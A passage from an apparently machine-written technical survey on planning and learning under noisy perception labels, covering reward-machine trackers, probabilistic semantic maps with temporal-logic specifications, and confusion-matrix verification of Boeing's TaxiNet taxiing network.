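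The learned machine can omit part of the task. If the building's layout makes it impossible to reach the office without passing the coffee machine, ILASP finds a smaller machine that mentions only the office. This machine fits every run the agent could record but omits half the task. Prob-IRM also has no proof of convergence. ISA provably finds a correct machine when labels are perfect, because it must explain every example, and Prob-IRM drops that requirement so that it can ignore noise. Parac and colleagues construct a task, with perfect labels, in which reaching either A or B counts as success, but the learner is penalized more for adding the transition for the second location than for ignoring the examples that need it. The learner then alternates forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. They consider this unlikely in practice, because each switch requires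 more new runs than the last, and the hundredth would come only after more than a billion runs of each kind.

### Adding knowledge of the world

IBU ignores much of what a designer knows, such as that a locked drawer cannot be open. Parac and Ardon build this knowledge into the tracker. For every machine state u they specify P(L | u), the probability of each true label L while the machine is in u. They combine it with the labeler's true and false positive rates, which give the probability P(L̃ | L) of the reported label L̃ when L is true. The new belief in state u′ is proportional to

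Σ_u ũ_{t−1}[u] Σ_L P(L | u) · 1[δ_u(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L),

and the tracker rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling matters, because a report that would be surprising in one machine state now lowers the belief in that state, something IBU cannot do without a transition out of it.

The difference was large on a simulated robot arm, where the labeler made many mistakes. The table shows the average share of successful episodes over five training runs for three of the four tasks. All the trackers did about equally well on the fourth task, placing a cube in a drawer.

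| Task | Naive | IBU | Parac and Ardon's tracker | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU did no better than Naive on any of the four tasks, so keeping probabilities does not by itself improve performance. The remaining gap in the second row comes from the labels for "drawer closed" and "window closed", which were the least reliable. The update still treats the labeler's errors as independent between steps, so a reflection that looks like an open drawer for fifty frames would count as fifty pieces of evidence, unless the designer's knowledge rules that reading out.

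*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) instead models uncertainty about which propositions are true in each state. In a world with finitely many states, the agent learns the reward machine as well as the policy, and keeps a probability for each proposition in each state. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every reading. A second reading of the same state therefore refines a single estimate and does not count as another chance of success, which avoids the digging error. To run the machine, the agent treats a proposition as true wherever its probability is at least 0.5. It restarts the learning of both machine and policy whenever the probabilities have changed substantially.

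The restarts are necessary because, when labels are wrong, there may be no reward machine that fits the observed rewards. In the paper's ten-cell office, the mistaken map shows an office in a cell that has none and coffee in a cell that contains an obstacle. The same label sequence can then lead to different rewards, which no machine that reads only labels can reproduce.

Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns a machine equivalent to the true one and a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof requires that, from some point on, the estimated labels match the true ones with probability above 0.5, and that episodes are long enough for the size of the world and the machine. The first condition could fail if the sensor always misreads one particular cell. The result does not bound the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy, so it does not give the probability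 that the agent's policy at a given time accomplishes the task.

### What the theorems cover and what they leave to experiment

None of these methods guarantees a minimum probability that a trained agent will satisfy its specification. They also all rely on some ground-truth information during training, which the agent will not have once deployed.

| Method | True information used in training | What the theorems establish |
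|---|---|---|
| Naive and IBU, as Li and colleagues test them | Rewards, and labels to train the labeler | Exact tracking if labels are perfect |
| TDM | Rewards, and the machine state at every step | Exact tracking if the predictor is ideal |
| Prob-IRM | The outcome of every episode, and the sensors' error rates | No convergence guarantee |
| Parac and Ardon's tracker | Labels on some trajectories, to estimate error rates | Rewards equal the machine's own if the belief is certain |
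| Verginis and colleagues | Rewards, and the sensors' error rates if known | A correct machine and policy in the limit, under two conditions |

Li and colleagues' framework needs true rewards during training, although the finished policy runs without them. Something has to determine whether the robot really delivered gold or really ran the red light. A simulator can do this easily, but a real road requires a second, better labeler or a person. Li and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work. Prob-IRM reduces it to one verdict per episode, but the agent then trains on its own beliefs.

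In the domains tested, trackers that account for how labels depend on each other, or on the state of the task, did as well as the alternatives or better. Eight training runs show how much the outcome of training varies, but they do not bound the failure rate of any one policy. To get such a bound, an engineer would have to freeze a trained policy, run it in many new independent episodes and judge each one with true labels. The test-trip calculation from the previous section would then give an upper bound on that policy's failure probability in that environment, however good or bad its tracker is.

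## Planning on a map whose labels are only beliefs

Unlike the agents in the previous section, which learned how to act by trial and error, a planner computes a route from a map. Robots often build their maps with semantic SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), software that combines camera and range data and attaches a class such as "door" or "table" to each object it finds. It produces a list of landmarks, each with one probability distribution over its position and another over its class. The statement "the robot is at the lab door" therefore has only some probability of being true at a given point on the route.

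Errors in a map persist, so a map that shows the lab where the office is will be wrong in the same way at every step of the trip. The basic per-step bound adds up a chance of error for each step, which makes it far too pessimistic here. The relevant quantity is the probability that the map is right about everything the route depends on.

### One confidence region for the whole map

Fu, Atanasov and colleagues (2015) built a planning method on this idea in *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps*. They model the positions of all landmarks with a joint Gaussian distribution and take a region of possible maps that contains the true one with probability δ. Their δ-confident labeling function returns a label for a robot state x only if all the maps in this region give x the same label. Otherwise it returns a blank, and the finite-state automaton that tracks progress through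 the LTL formula stays in its current state.

Suppose the robot must come within 1 m of a shelf whose estimated position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction. The 95% region is a disc of radius 2.45 × 0.3 ≈ 0.73 m around the estimate. The robot is within 1 m of every point in that disc only if it stands within about 0.27 m of the estimated position, so the function returns "at the shelf" only there. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the disc has a radius of 1.22 m, so the function never returns "at the shelf".

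Planning is now a deterministic shortest-path problem. The planner searches over pairs (x, q) of robot state and automaton state for the shortest path to an accepting q. Fu and colleagues use A*, a standard search algorithm, and guide it with a lower bound on the remaining path length derived from the automaton. If no path exists, the robot can lower δ or decline the task.

A route accepted on the confident labels satisfies the formula in the real building with probability at least δ. If the true map lies in the region, every label the planner used is correct, and the true trace is the planner's trace with the blanks filled in. In a task such as "visit the shelf, and later the door", extra labels in between cannot undo progress, so the true trace also satisfies the formula. The bound does not depend on the route's length because every step relies on the same event, that the true map lies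 in the region.

The paper's theorem states that the probability of success is exactly δ, but the argument supports only "at least δ", because a route can also succeed when the true map lies outside the region. For example, when the shelf's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a planner with δ = 0.5 accepts a route to the estimated position, where the chance of being within 1 m of the shelf is 0.86. The written proof also moves from each label being right with probability δ to the whole sequence being right with probability δ. That inference fails in general, and the conclusion holds here only because the labels at every step are right whenever the true map lies inside the region.

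For "never" requirements, a state left blank could still cause a collision, so Fu and colleagues treat a state as a violation if it is unsafe in any map in the region. Both rules depend on the same event, that the true map lies in the region, so the robot reaches its goals and stays safe with joint probability at least δ.

The region has to cover all the landmarks jointly. In an illustration, Fu and colleagues draw a separate 95% ellipse around each of two landmarks. If the position errors are independent, both ellipses contain their landmarks with probability 0.90, so a route that relies on both has a guarantee of 0.90. A joint ellipsoid raises this to 0.95 but is larger. For ten landmarks with equal and independent errors, it extends 5.6 standard deviations from each estimate, compared with 2.45 for a single landmark. Ten separate 99.5% discs extend only 3.26 standard deviations, and by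 the union bound they also contain all ten landmarks with probability at least 0.95. The proof works for any region with the required probability, so a planner can use the smaller discs.

In simulation, the robot had to visit a triangle, then two places defined by pairs of shapes, and at some point a hexagon, without getting stuck between two squares. At δ = 0.95, the planner rejected one triangle because its position was too uncertain, and took a less efficient route to another. At δ = 0.5, it went to the triangle it had rejected. Fu and colleagues show these routes but do not report how often the routes succeed on maps drawn from the distribution.

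They also assume that every landmark's class is known. The definition extends easily to uncertain classes, since a region can contain maps that differ in classes as well as positions. For example, if a region contains the true positions with probability 0.97 and a set of class assignments contains the true one with probability 0.98, then together they contain the true map with probability at least 0.95.

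### Formulas about beliefs

Another approach keeps the usual planning methods but changes the propositions. *Planning with SiMBA* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2022) considers a robot that knows the map but is unsure of its own position. A belief proposition for a region is true when the robot's belief assigns probability above 1 − α to being in that region. The planner then looks for a sequence of beliefs that satisfies an LTL formula over these propositions. In an underwater task, the planner sends the robot close to the surface for good position readings before it enters a cave, because "in the target area" can be true only if the belief is precise.

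With α = 0.05, the negation of "in the obstacle" holds whenever the probability of being there is at most 0.95, even if the robot has a 94% chance of being inside. Ho and colleagues therefore add a second proposition for each region, which is true when the robot is *outside* with probability at least 1 − α.

In *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020) apply thresholds to maps in which the landmarks' positions and classes are both uncertain. For each landmark, they multiply the probability that it is within range by the probability that it has the required class. "Near a person" is true if the largest of these products reaches a threshold. The user sets a separate threshold for each proposition, so avoiding a collision can be treated as more important than reaching a goal.

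Taking the largest product is cautious when the robot has to reach something, but it can be unsafe when the specification negates the proposition, as in "not near a pole". Suppose "near a pole" counts as true once its probability reaches 0.05, and ten landmarks each have a probability of 0.04 of being a pole within range. The proposition stays false, so the robot may proceed, even though the chance that at least one pole is within range is 0.34 if the errors are independent.

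Gaussian distribution temporal logic goes further by placing requirements directly on the belief, which a Gaussian describes by a mean and a covariance. Tumova and colleagues mention it as a language for planning with noisy perception. They also give an example in a related logic based on STL, in which a robot must stay in an area until its position uncertainty is low and must move slowly whenever the uncertainty is high. These requirements concern the estimate itself, so a formula over beliefs is the natural way to write them. But "visit the lab" concerns the building, so a formula over beliefs can be satisfied when the robot has not visited the lab, or violated when it has.

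Suppose the delivery robot must visit the kitchen, the lab, the office and the mail room. The map labels each room with belief 0.95, and the planner treats a proposition as true if its belief is at least 0.95. A route through the four rooms then satisfies the belief formula, but the real task succeeds only if all four labels are right. By the union bound, the probability that they are all right is at least 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80, and it is exactly 0.80 if no two labels are ever wrong together. If the errors are independent, the probability is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. It reaches 0.95 only if the labels are always all right or all wrong together. To guarantee 0.95 without knowing how the errors are related, the planner needs a belief of 0.9875 in each label.

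The confident labeling function, extended to classes, handles this case correctly. If the errors are independent, any set of maps with probability 0.95 includes some in which one of the rooms belongs to a different class, so the planner rejects the route at δ = 0.95. It accepts the route at δ = 0.80.

A belief formula can also be false when the task is likely to succeed. Suppose the robot needs any working printer, and each of two rooms has one with probability 0.8, independently. Neither room reaches the threshold of 0.95 under the beliefs held before the trip, yet a robot that visits both finds a working printer with probability 0.96. With "always", the gap between the probability at each step and the probability for the whole trip grows with time. If a robot is safe with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps, the union bound guarantees nothing about the whole trip, and under independence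 the probability of staying safe throughout is only 0.36.

The theorem in *Planning with SiMBA* guarantees only that the sequence of beliefs satisfies the formula, and Ho and colleagues do not claim a probability for the whole task. The 90% success rate in their drone delivery test, which uses thresholds of 0.99, is the share of 100 planning runs that found a plan within two minutes. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) assumes that every future measurement will equal its predicted value, which keeps the estimated position on the planned path. Real measurements will shift the estimate, so the robot's actual beliefs may violate a formula that the predicted ones satisfied.

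### Computing the probability of the whole task

*Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2026) avoids this gap by computing the probability that the whole task succeeds. The planner keeps a joint distribution over the true labels and the automaton state. When the robot enters a region, the automaton advances separately in each possible world, according to the region's label in that world. When the robot looks at a region, the plan branches on the possible readings, and Bayes' rule updates the distribution in each branch. The success probability is the total probability of accepting states at the ends of the branches.

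The planner keeps labels and progress in one distribution, so it counts a wrong label only once, however often the route depends on it. This avoids the mistake of independent belief updating, which let a robot gain confidence by digging repeatedly in the same spot. The planner also treats a second look from the same viewing area as no new evidence, because a blocked view or bad lighting would affect both looks.

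Within the model, a policy the search returns succeeds with at least the stated probability, and more computing time can only improve the result. In one example, a drone checks three forest sites for fire, then leaves by one exit to report a fire or by another if there is none. It starts with the belief that the sites are burning with probabilities 0.35, 0.84 and 0.89, and the computed probability of success is 0.93. That figure is calculated from the planner's own prior and sensor model, not from a count of successful flights.

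### Labels that the robot discovers on the way

*Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) studies robots that can resolve their uncertainty about labels by going to look. The model is a probabilistically labeled decision process with finitely many states, such as the cells of a grid, and deterministic moves between them. Each state x has a fixed true label that the robot does not know, and a distribution p_L(x, l) over its possible labels l.

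The planner adds a "trash" state for violations to the task's automaton, then combines the automaton with this process. If the robot moves to cell x′ while the automaton is in state s, the probability that the automaton goes to s′ is the sum of p_L(x′, l) over all labels l that cause that transition. Each step costs β, and entering the trash state costs β/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, a run that violates the task or never finishes has a total discounted cost of 100, while one that finishes in ten steps costs 9.6. A policy's expected cost is therefore below 100 exactly when it has some chance of success. The planner finds the policy with the lowest expected cost by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated cost of each state until the estimates converge.

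As the robot moves, its sensors reveal the true labels of its own cell and of all cells within h steps (h ≥ 1). The planner sets the probability of each revealed label to 1 and of the alternatives to 0. If any entry of p_L changes, the planner computes a new policy.

Taheri and Aksaray prove that the robot is certain to complete the task. Since the robot sees every neighbouring cell before entering it, it never enters one that would violate the task. Each policy then leads it to complete the task or reveal another label, and because the number of cells is finite, it eventually finishes or knows the whole map. The proof assumes that the sensors read nearby labels without error and that at every moment some policy has a nonzero chance of success, which rules out dead ends such as a one-way door.

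The beliefs affect only how long the robot takes, as long as they never rule out every way of completing the task. All the risk then comes from the sensor, which Taheri and Aksaray consider accurate enough in most modern robots. If the sensor misread each cell with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one wrong reading on a 36-cell map would be as high as 0.36 by the union bound, or 0.30 with independent errors. The real-drone experiments avoid this problem by marking locations with AprilTags, printed patterns designed for cameras to identify.

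In simulation, the robot had to find a pick-up point and then a delivery point on 500 maps of 36 cells.

| Planner | Maps completed | Mean steps when completed | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and Aksaray's | 500 | 9.75 | 9 |
| Earlier offline planner | 139 | 6 | 6 |
| Earlier planner with belief updates and replanning | 500 | 10.67 | 8.5 |

The earlier planner assumes that labels appear and disappear in known cells at an unknown frequency, so its robot may wait forever in an empty cell for a pick-up point to appear. Adding belief updates and replanning to the earlier planner removes all of these failures, though the new planner's mean route is still about 9% shorter. Taheri and Aksaray drew the 500 maps from the robot's initial belief, adding a pick-up or delivery point where the draw produced none, so the simulations do not show how much longer the routes become when the belief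 is wrong.

### Testing the beliefs

The other guarantees in this section require the map's probabilities to be calibrated, so that about 95% of the labels given probability 0.95 are correct. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, argue that the probabilities in semantic maps are not calibrated, because the sensor models behind them are inaccurate. They tested the consequences on a simulated ground robot that had to stay at least 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees.

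Sundarsingh and colleagues compared three planners in about 60 random environments. The first used the most likely label of each map cell. The second treated the map's probabilities as correct and, for each cell, kept the most likely labels until their combined probability reached the target. The third used conformal prediction. For each of 50 calibration environments with known labels, the researchers recorded the largest error the map made about any cell at any time on ten sample routes. They used these 50 numbers to decide how improbable a label must be before the planner can ignore it. The second and third planners stayed as far from each cell as the most demanding of its remaining labels required.

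| How the planner uses the map | Target | True label kept in every cell | Missions completed | Mean path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | none | 10% | 66% | 49 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 95% | 58% | 93% | 70 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 90% | 42% | 77% | 66 m |
| Conformal prediction | 95% | 93% | 98% | 75 m |
| Conformal prediction | 90% | 90% | 97% | 72 m |

The face-value planner fell well short of its targets, which could be due to miscalibration, to how it applies the targets, or to both. It applies the target to each cell separately, whereas the third column requires every cell to be right throughout the run, so even perfectly calibrated cells could fail that test, as with the four rooms. The conformal method uses one score for each environment, so it controls the joint event directly, much as Fu and colleagues' confidence region does. A cell where a person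 stood partly behind trees gives clearer evidence of overconfidence. The face-value planner kept only the label "tree" for that cell, while the conformal planner also kept "person" and "free space".

A belief can be wrong in its prior, its sensor model or its stated spread, and each has a different effect:

- If landmark positions are twice as uncertain as the map states, a 95% disc contains its landmark with probability only 0.53. The guarantee from a confidence region on that landmark falls to the same figure.
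- If the four rooms are each labeled correctly with probability 0.85 instead of 0.95, the chance that all four are right falls from 0.81 to 0.52 under independence.
- If one room in ten is a lab and the camera is right 80% of the time, a single "lab" reading justifies a belief of 0.31. A planner that starts from a prior of 0.5 arrives at 0.8. Further independent readings would correct this mistake.
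- Starting from a correct prior of 0.5, three independent "lab" readings from that camera justify a belief of 0.98. If a misleading sign on the door fools the camera from every angle, the belief should stay at 0.8.

If the model's probability for every event is within η of the true probability, a plan with computed success probability p succeeds with probability at least p − η. This bound is hard to apply because η covers the whole map and all the readings together, and nobody measures it directly.

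Good calibration on average is also not enough, because the planner chooses which labels to rely on. Across a building, 95% of the labels assigned probability 0.95 may be correct, even though those for rooms behind glass are correct less often. If the shortest routes go through those rooms, the planner will rely on the least reliable labels.

To test the confidence region directly, a team would therefore count whole buildings instead of cells. The team would map buildings that people have already surveyed and check whether the region contains each building's true map. If it did for all of 59 independently chosen buildings, the team could conclude, at 95% confidence, that the region contains the true map at least 95% of the time.

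## An aircraft taxiing system checked from its confusion matrix

Testing the beliefs in a map takes whole surveyed buildings. Errors are easier to count when a network estimates position from each camera image separately, because every test image with a known true position is a trial. An engineer can sort the errors into a confusion matrix and compute how they affect the whole system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centerline of a taxiway.

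### The taxiing system

TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from a colour image taken by a camera on the aircraft. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centerline in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline. A controller converts the two estimates into a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats.

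The aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the centerline, because it would then be off the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35° away from the centerline, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre back. Both are "always" requirements, so a run fails as soon as it reaches an error state, and the analysis computes the probability that this happens within a given number of steps. The limit on steps is necessary because every state in this model has some chance of leading to an error, so with unlimited steps the probability is 1.

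TaxiNet's labels are used to steer the aircraft, but whether a run meets the requirements depends on the aircraft's true position, which the model also tracks.

To make the model finite, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide positions into five classes: center (within 1.6 m), left and right (1.6 to 4.8 m), and far left and far right (4.8 to 8 m). Headings fall into three classes: straight (within about 11.7°), left and right. This gives 15 states, plus the error states.

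### Replacing the camera and the network

A single position on the taxiway can produce countless images, depending on light, weather and the state of the camera. Nobody can model all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore remove both the camera and the network from the model and put a random map α in their place. For a true state s and an estimated state s_est,

α(s, s_est) = Pr[the network outputs s_est | the image was taken in state s].

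These probabilities are estimates from 11,108 labelled images. Each is the fraction of images from s that the network assigned to s_est. The heading matrix is shown below, with the probabilities in brackets.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
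| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The network gets the heading class right for 70% of images and the position class right for 62%, but its accuracy varies widely with the true class. It recognises a left heading almost always and a right heading only about half the time, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's placement.

Each row's probabilities are calculated from that row's total, so the analysis does not depend on how many test images came from each state. If a new controller makes the aircraft spend more time heading right, the right-heading row applies more often, but its probabilities stay the same. An overall accuracy of 70% would depend on how often the aircraft is in each state.

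The size of α depends only on the number of classes, so the method works equally well however many parameters the network has. As a further simplification, Păsăreanu and colleagues use separate matrices for position and heading, and treat the two errors as independent given the true state.

### Two steps by hand

The published model is small enough to check with a calculator. If the aircraft starts on the centerline, heading straight, the position matrix gives a probability of 0.842 that the estimate is "center", 0.010 that it is "left" and 0.148 that it is "right". Multiplying these by the first row of the heading matrix gives the probability of each pair of position and heading estimates.

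| Estimated position | Estimated heading | Probability | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | Straight | 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.5684 | Straight |
| Center | Left | 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.2560 | Turn right |
| Center | Right | 0.842 × 0.021 = 0.0177 | Turn left |
| Left | Straight | 0.010 × 0.675 = 0.0068 | Turn right |
| Left | Left | 0.010 × 0.304 = 0.0030 | Turn right |
| Left | Right | 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.0002 | Straight |
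| Right | Straight | 0.148 × 0.675 = 0.0999 | Turn left |
| Right | Left | 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.0450 | Straight |
| Right | Right | 0.148 × 0.021 = 0.0031 | Turn left |

The right turns add up to 0.2658 and the left turns to 0.1207, so the controller turns a perfectly aligned aircraft off its heading with probability of about 0.39. In two rows, the position and heading errors cancel out and the aircraft still goes straight.

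A mistaken right turn puts the aircraft in the "right" class for both position and heading. A second right turn would then take it past 35°. In this state, the position estimate is "center" with probability 0.339 and "left" with probability 0.001, and the heading probabilities come from the last row of the heading matrix. Three pairs of estimates lead to another right turn:

- center and left: 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.03627
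- left and straight: 0.001 × 0.377 = 0.00038
- left and left: 0.001 × 0.107 = 0.00011

Their sum is 0.03676, so this route to a heading error has probability 0.2658 × 0.03676 = 0.00977. After a mistaken left turn, the only pair with nonzero probability that leads to another left turn is "right" and "straight", at 0.001 × 0.043 = 0.000043. That route adds 0.1207 × 0.000043 = 0.000005. The probability of a heading error by the second step is about 0.0098.

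The basic bound from the first section would be almost useless here. An aircraft with perfect labels would always go straight, so every failure is due to wrong estimates. The probability that at least one of the first two pairs of estimates is wrong is 1 − 0.5684² ≈ 0.68, about 70 times the probability of a heading error. Unlike the basic bound, the Markov chain accounts for the controller correcting most mistakes at the next step.

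The aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The most likely way is a mistaken right turn followed by two steps straight ahead, with probability 0.2658 × 0.1989 × 0.1718 ≈ 0.0091. For longer runs, Păsăreanu and colleagues use PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, which takes less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30.

These figures come from a very coarse model of the aircraft. In the model, an aircraft on the centerline with a "straight" heading stays there as long as it goes straight. A real aircraft pointing 10° to one side also counts as "straight", but it would drift out of the 1.6 m band within about 10 m. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer classes and to validate the model with hardware simulations.

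### Discarding suspicious images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which checks each image before the controller uses the network's estimate. The guard consists of rules about the values of neurons inside TaxiNet. A tool called Prophecy learned the rules from a separate set of 5,554 images, using decision trees to find neuron values associated with an error of more than 1 m or 5°. One such rule combines eight inequalities, and all 755 images in the set that satisfied it had errors that large.

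If an image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After discarding ten images in a row, it aborts. Of the 11,108 test images, 82.1% match none of the rules. Among these, accuracy rises from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position.

The guard lowers the probability of both kinds of error in the PRISM results. Repeating the two-step calculation with the new matrices gives a heading error probability of 0.0043, less than half the earlier value. Most of the gain comes from one entry, the probability of estimating a right heading as left, which falls from 0.107 to 0.048. Other entries get slightly worse. For example, when the aircraft is to the right of the centerline, the probability that the network estimates its position correctly falls from 0.658 to 0.628. The safety gain therefore depends on which errors the guard removes, so a change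 in overall accuracy would not predict it.

The calculated risk of aborting is very small, but it depends on the doubtful assumption that each new image fails the check independently. With a failure probability of 0.179 per image, ten failures in a row have probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But an image taken a moment later usually contains the same glare or shadow. If the cause of the failure always persisted, the system would abort at nearly 18% of its readings. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays still while the system takes new images, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling.

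### Confidence intervals

Because the entries of a confusion matrix are estimates from a finite number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that uses the raw counts to compute a confidence interval for the probability of violating a requirement. FACT first derives an algebraic formula for this probability in terms of the unknown matrix entries, then finds the smallest and largest values consistent with the counts.

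The computation time of both stages grows quickly with the horizon. With a limit of two hours, FACT could not go beyond a horizon of 4, which in the published code allows three moves of the aircraft, the minimum needed to leave the taxiway. Even these results required leaving out every transition that never occurred in the data, such as estimating a left heading as right. For one property at a horizon of 3, FACT took 141 seconds with these transitions and 6 seconds without them, and the intervals were nearly the same.

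An error with a count of zero in the confusion matrix may still be possible. With no such error in 2,101 images of left headings, we can claim with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.0014. Allowing for this raises the result of the two-step calculation from 0.0098 to at most 0.0099, but the effect could be larger over longer runs or with fewer images.

An interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error. If the 11,108 images are independent, the network's overall heading accuracy of 70% has a 95% interval of less than one percentage point either side. The interval should be wider if many of the images are neighbouring frames from the same video. Neither interval would show that the images came from the wrong conditions.

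### The same construction for any formula

Putting a confusion matrix into a Markov chain is useful well beyond taxiing. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Apurva Badithela, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and Richard Murray, sets out the general version described in the first section. It works for any LTL formula, but it needs a separate chain for each true state of the environment, and that state must not change during the run.

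The example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a sidewalk next to cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, the car must stop at cell 56. If the sidewalk is empty or holds some other object, the car must not stop there. The car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. When it detects an object, it slows to a speed of 1. When it detects nothing, it speeds up, and when it detects a pedestrian, it follows a controller designed to stop in the right place. The classifier reports a real pedestrian as "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, as "object" with probability 2/15 and as "empty" with probability 3/15.

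Starting at a speed of 10, the car must slow down at every step to stop in time. An "object" report also slows it down, so this mistake is harmless until the last step. The car stops correctly if the classifier reports "pedestrian" or "object" nine times and then "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.) A slower car has more time to recover from a wrong report, and its probability of success is generally higher.

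Badithela and colleagues also vary the classifier's precision, the share of "pedestrian" reports that are right, and its recall, the share of real pedestrians it reports. Developers can usually raise one only by lowering the other. In the matrices they construct, a recall of 0.9 with a precision of 0.6 means the classifier reports an empty sidewalk as a pedestrian with probability 0.3. With a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9, this probability falls to 0.03. Higher recall makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody is there, which violates the other requirement. Designers of safety-critical systems typically favour recall, and they can use the model to calculate how much this lowers the probability of meeting the other requirement.

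### Bright and dark images

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of inputs to the network stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of lighting by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images, 54% on the dark ones and 70% overall. A confidence interval around the overall accuracy would not include either of the other two figures.

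Watson and colleagues built one Markov chain for each lighting condition and computed the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts aligned with probability at least 0.9, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining 0.1.

| Light in the first and second stretch | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
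| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn anew at every step | 0.307 |

The last row uses the original approach, with one matrix for all images. This implies that the light can switch between bright and dark from one step to the next, with each occurring in the same proportion as in the data. The result, 0.307, is ten times the true figure for a trip in bright light and just over half the true figure for a trip in the dark.

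The combined figure of 0.307 works better as an average over many trips. The three accuracies imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of trips were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average probability of an error would be at most 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551 ≈ 0.33, which is close to the combined figure. But an airport deciding whether to use the system tonight needs the bound for dark conditions, 0.551.

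Separate chains also let us bound the risk without knowing in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that every 20-step stretch preserves, whatever the light. While the condition holds, each stretch must cause an error with probability at most ε, so the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. They prove this with ε = 0.01 for bright light alone. For any mixture of bright and dark, they need ε = 0.306, so the bound after three stretches is 0.67. They caution against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because the model of the aircraft is so simple.

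### Errors that persist from one image to the next

Even when the lighting stays the same, the chain samples errors independently at each step. But successive images from a slowly moving camera look much alike, so a patch of tar that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. A confusion matrix can't show this correlation because it counts each image separately.

Suppose the conditions affecting the images stay the same for both steps of the two-step calculation. According to the matrices, 26.6% of conditions cause a right turn when the aircraft is aligned, and 3.7% cause one when it is already off to the right, but the matrices don't determine how far these two groups overlap. If the overlap is as large as possible, the probability of a heading error is 0.037, nearly four times the computed 0.0098. If there is no overlap, the probability is zero. By the same reasoning,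 the probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps could be anywhere from zero to 0.19, compared with a computed value of 0.0091.

In TaxiNet's data, the dangerous errors do occur together. Watson and colleagues publish the part of their matrices that covers an aircraft on the centerline. The network reported an aligned aircraft as heading left in 621 dark images and 44 bright ones, and an aircraft heading right as heading left in 23 dark images and one bright one. So the darkness that causes one mistaken right turn also makes a second more likely.

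Persistence can also help. The fast car in the pedestrian example stops correctly with probability 0.09 when the classifier draws a new report at every step. If the first report were repeated at every step, the probability would be 10/15, or about 0.67, because a correct classification would stay correct. An engineer therefore needs to know how the errors affect the controller to tell whether the independent model gives a pessimistic or an optimistic estimate.

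Studies of driving also find that the timing of errors matters. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car follows another vehicle that its sensors sometimes fail to detect. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, gives the example of rain that makes a car misplace an oncoming vehicle in several frames in a row. The car then misjudges the vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it. The paper proposes bounding the probability of such sequences separately for each condition, using an expression that allows for the errors' shared cause.

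A direct test for taxiing would be to record whole runs and compare the network's outputs immediately after an error with the corresponding row of the matrix. If they differ, the modeler can add the relevant condition, such as light or the previous error, to the chain's state. This requires more data because each condition needs its own matrix.

### Using the matrix while the aircraft moves

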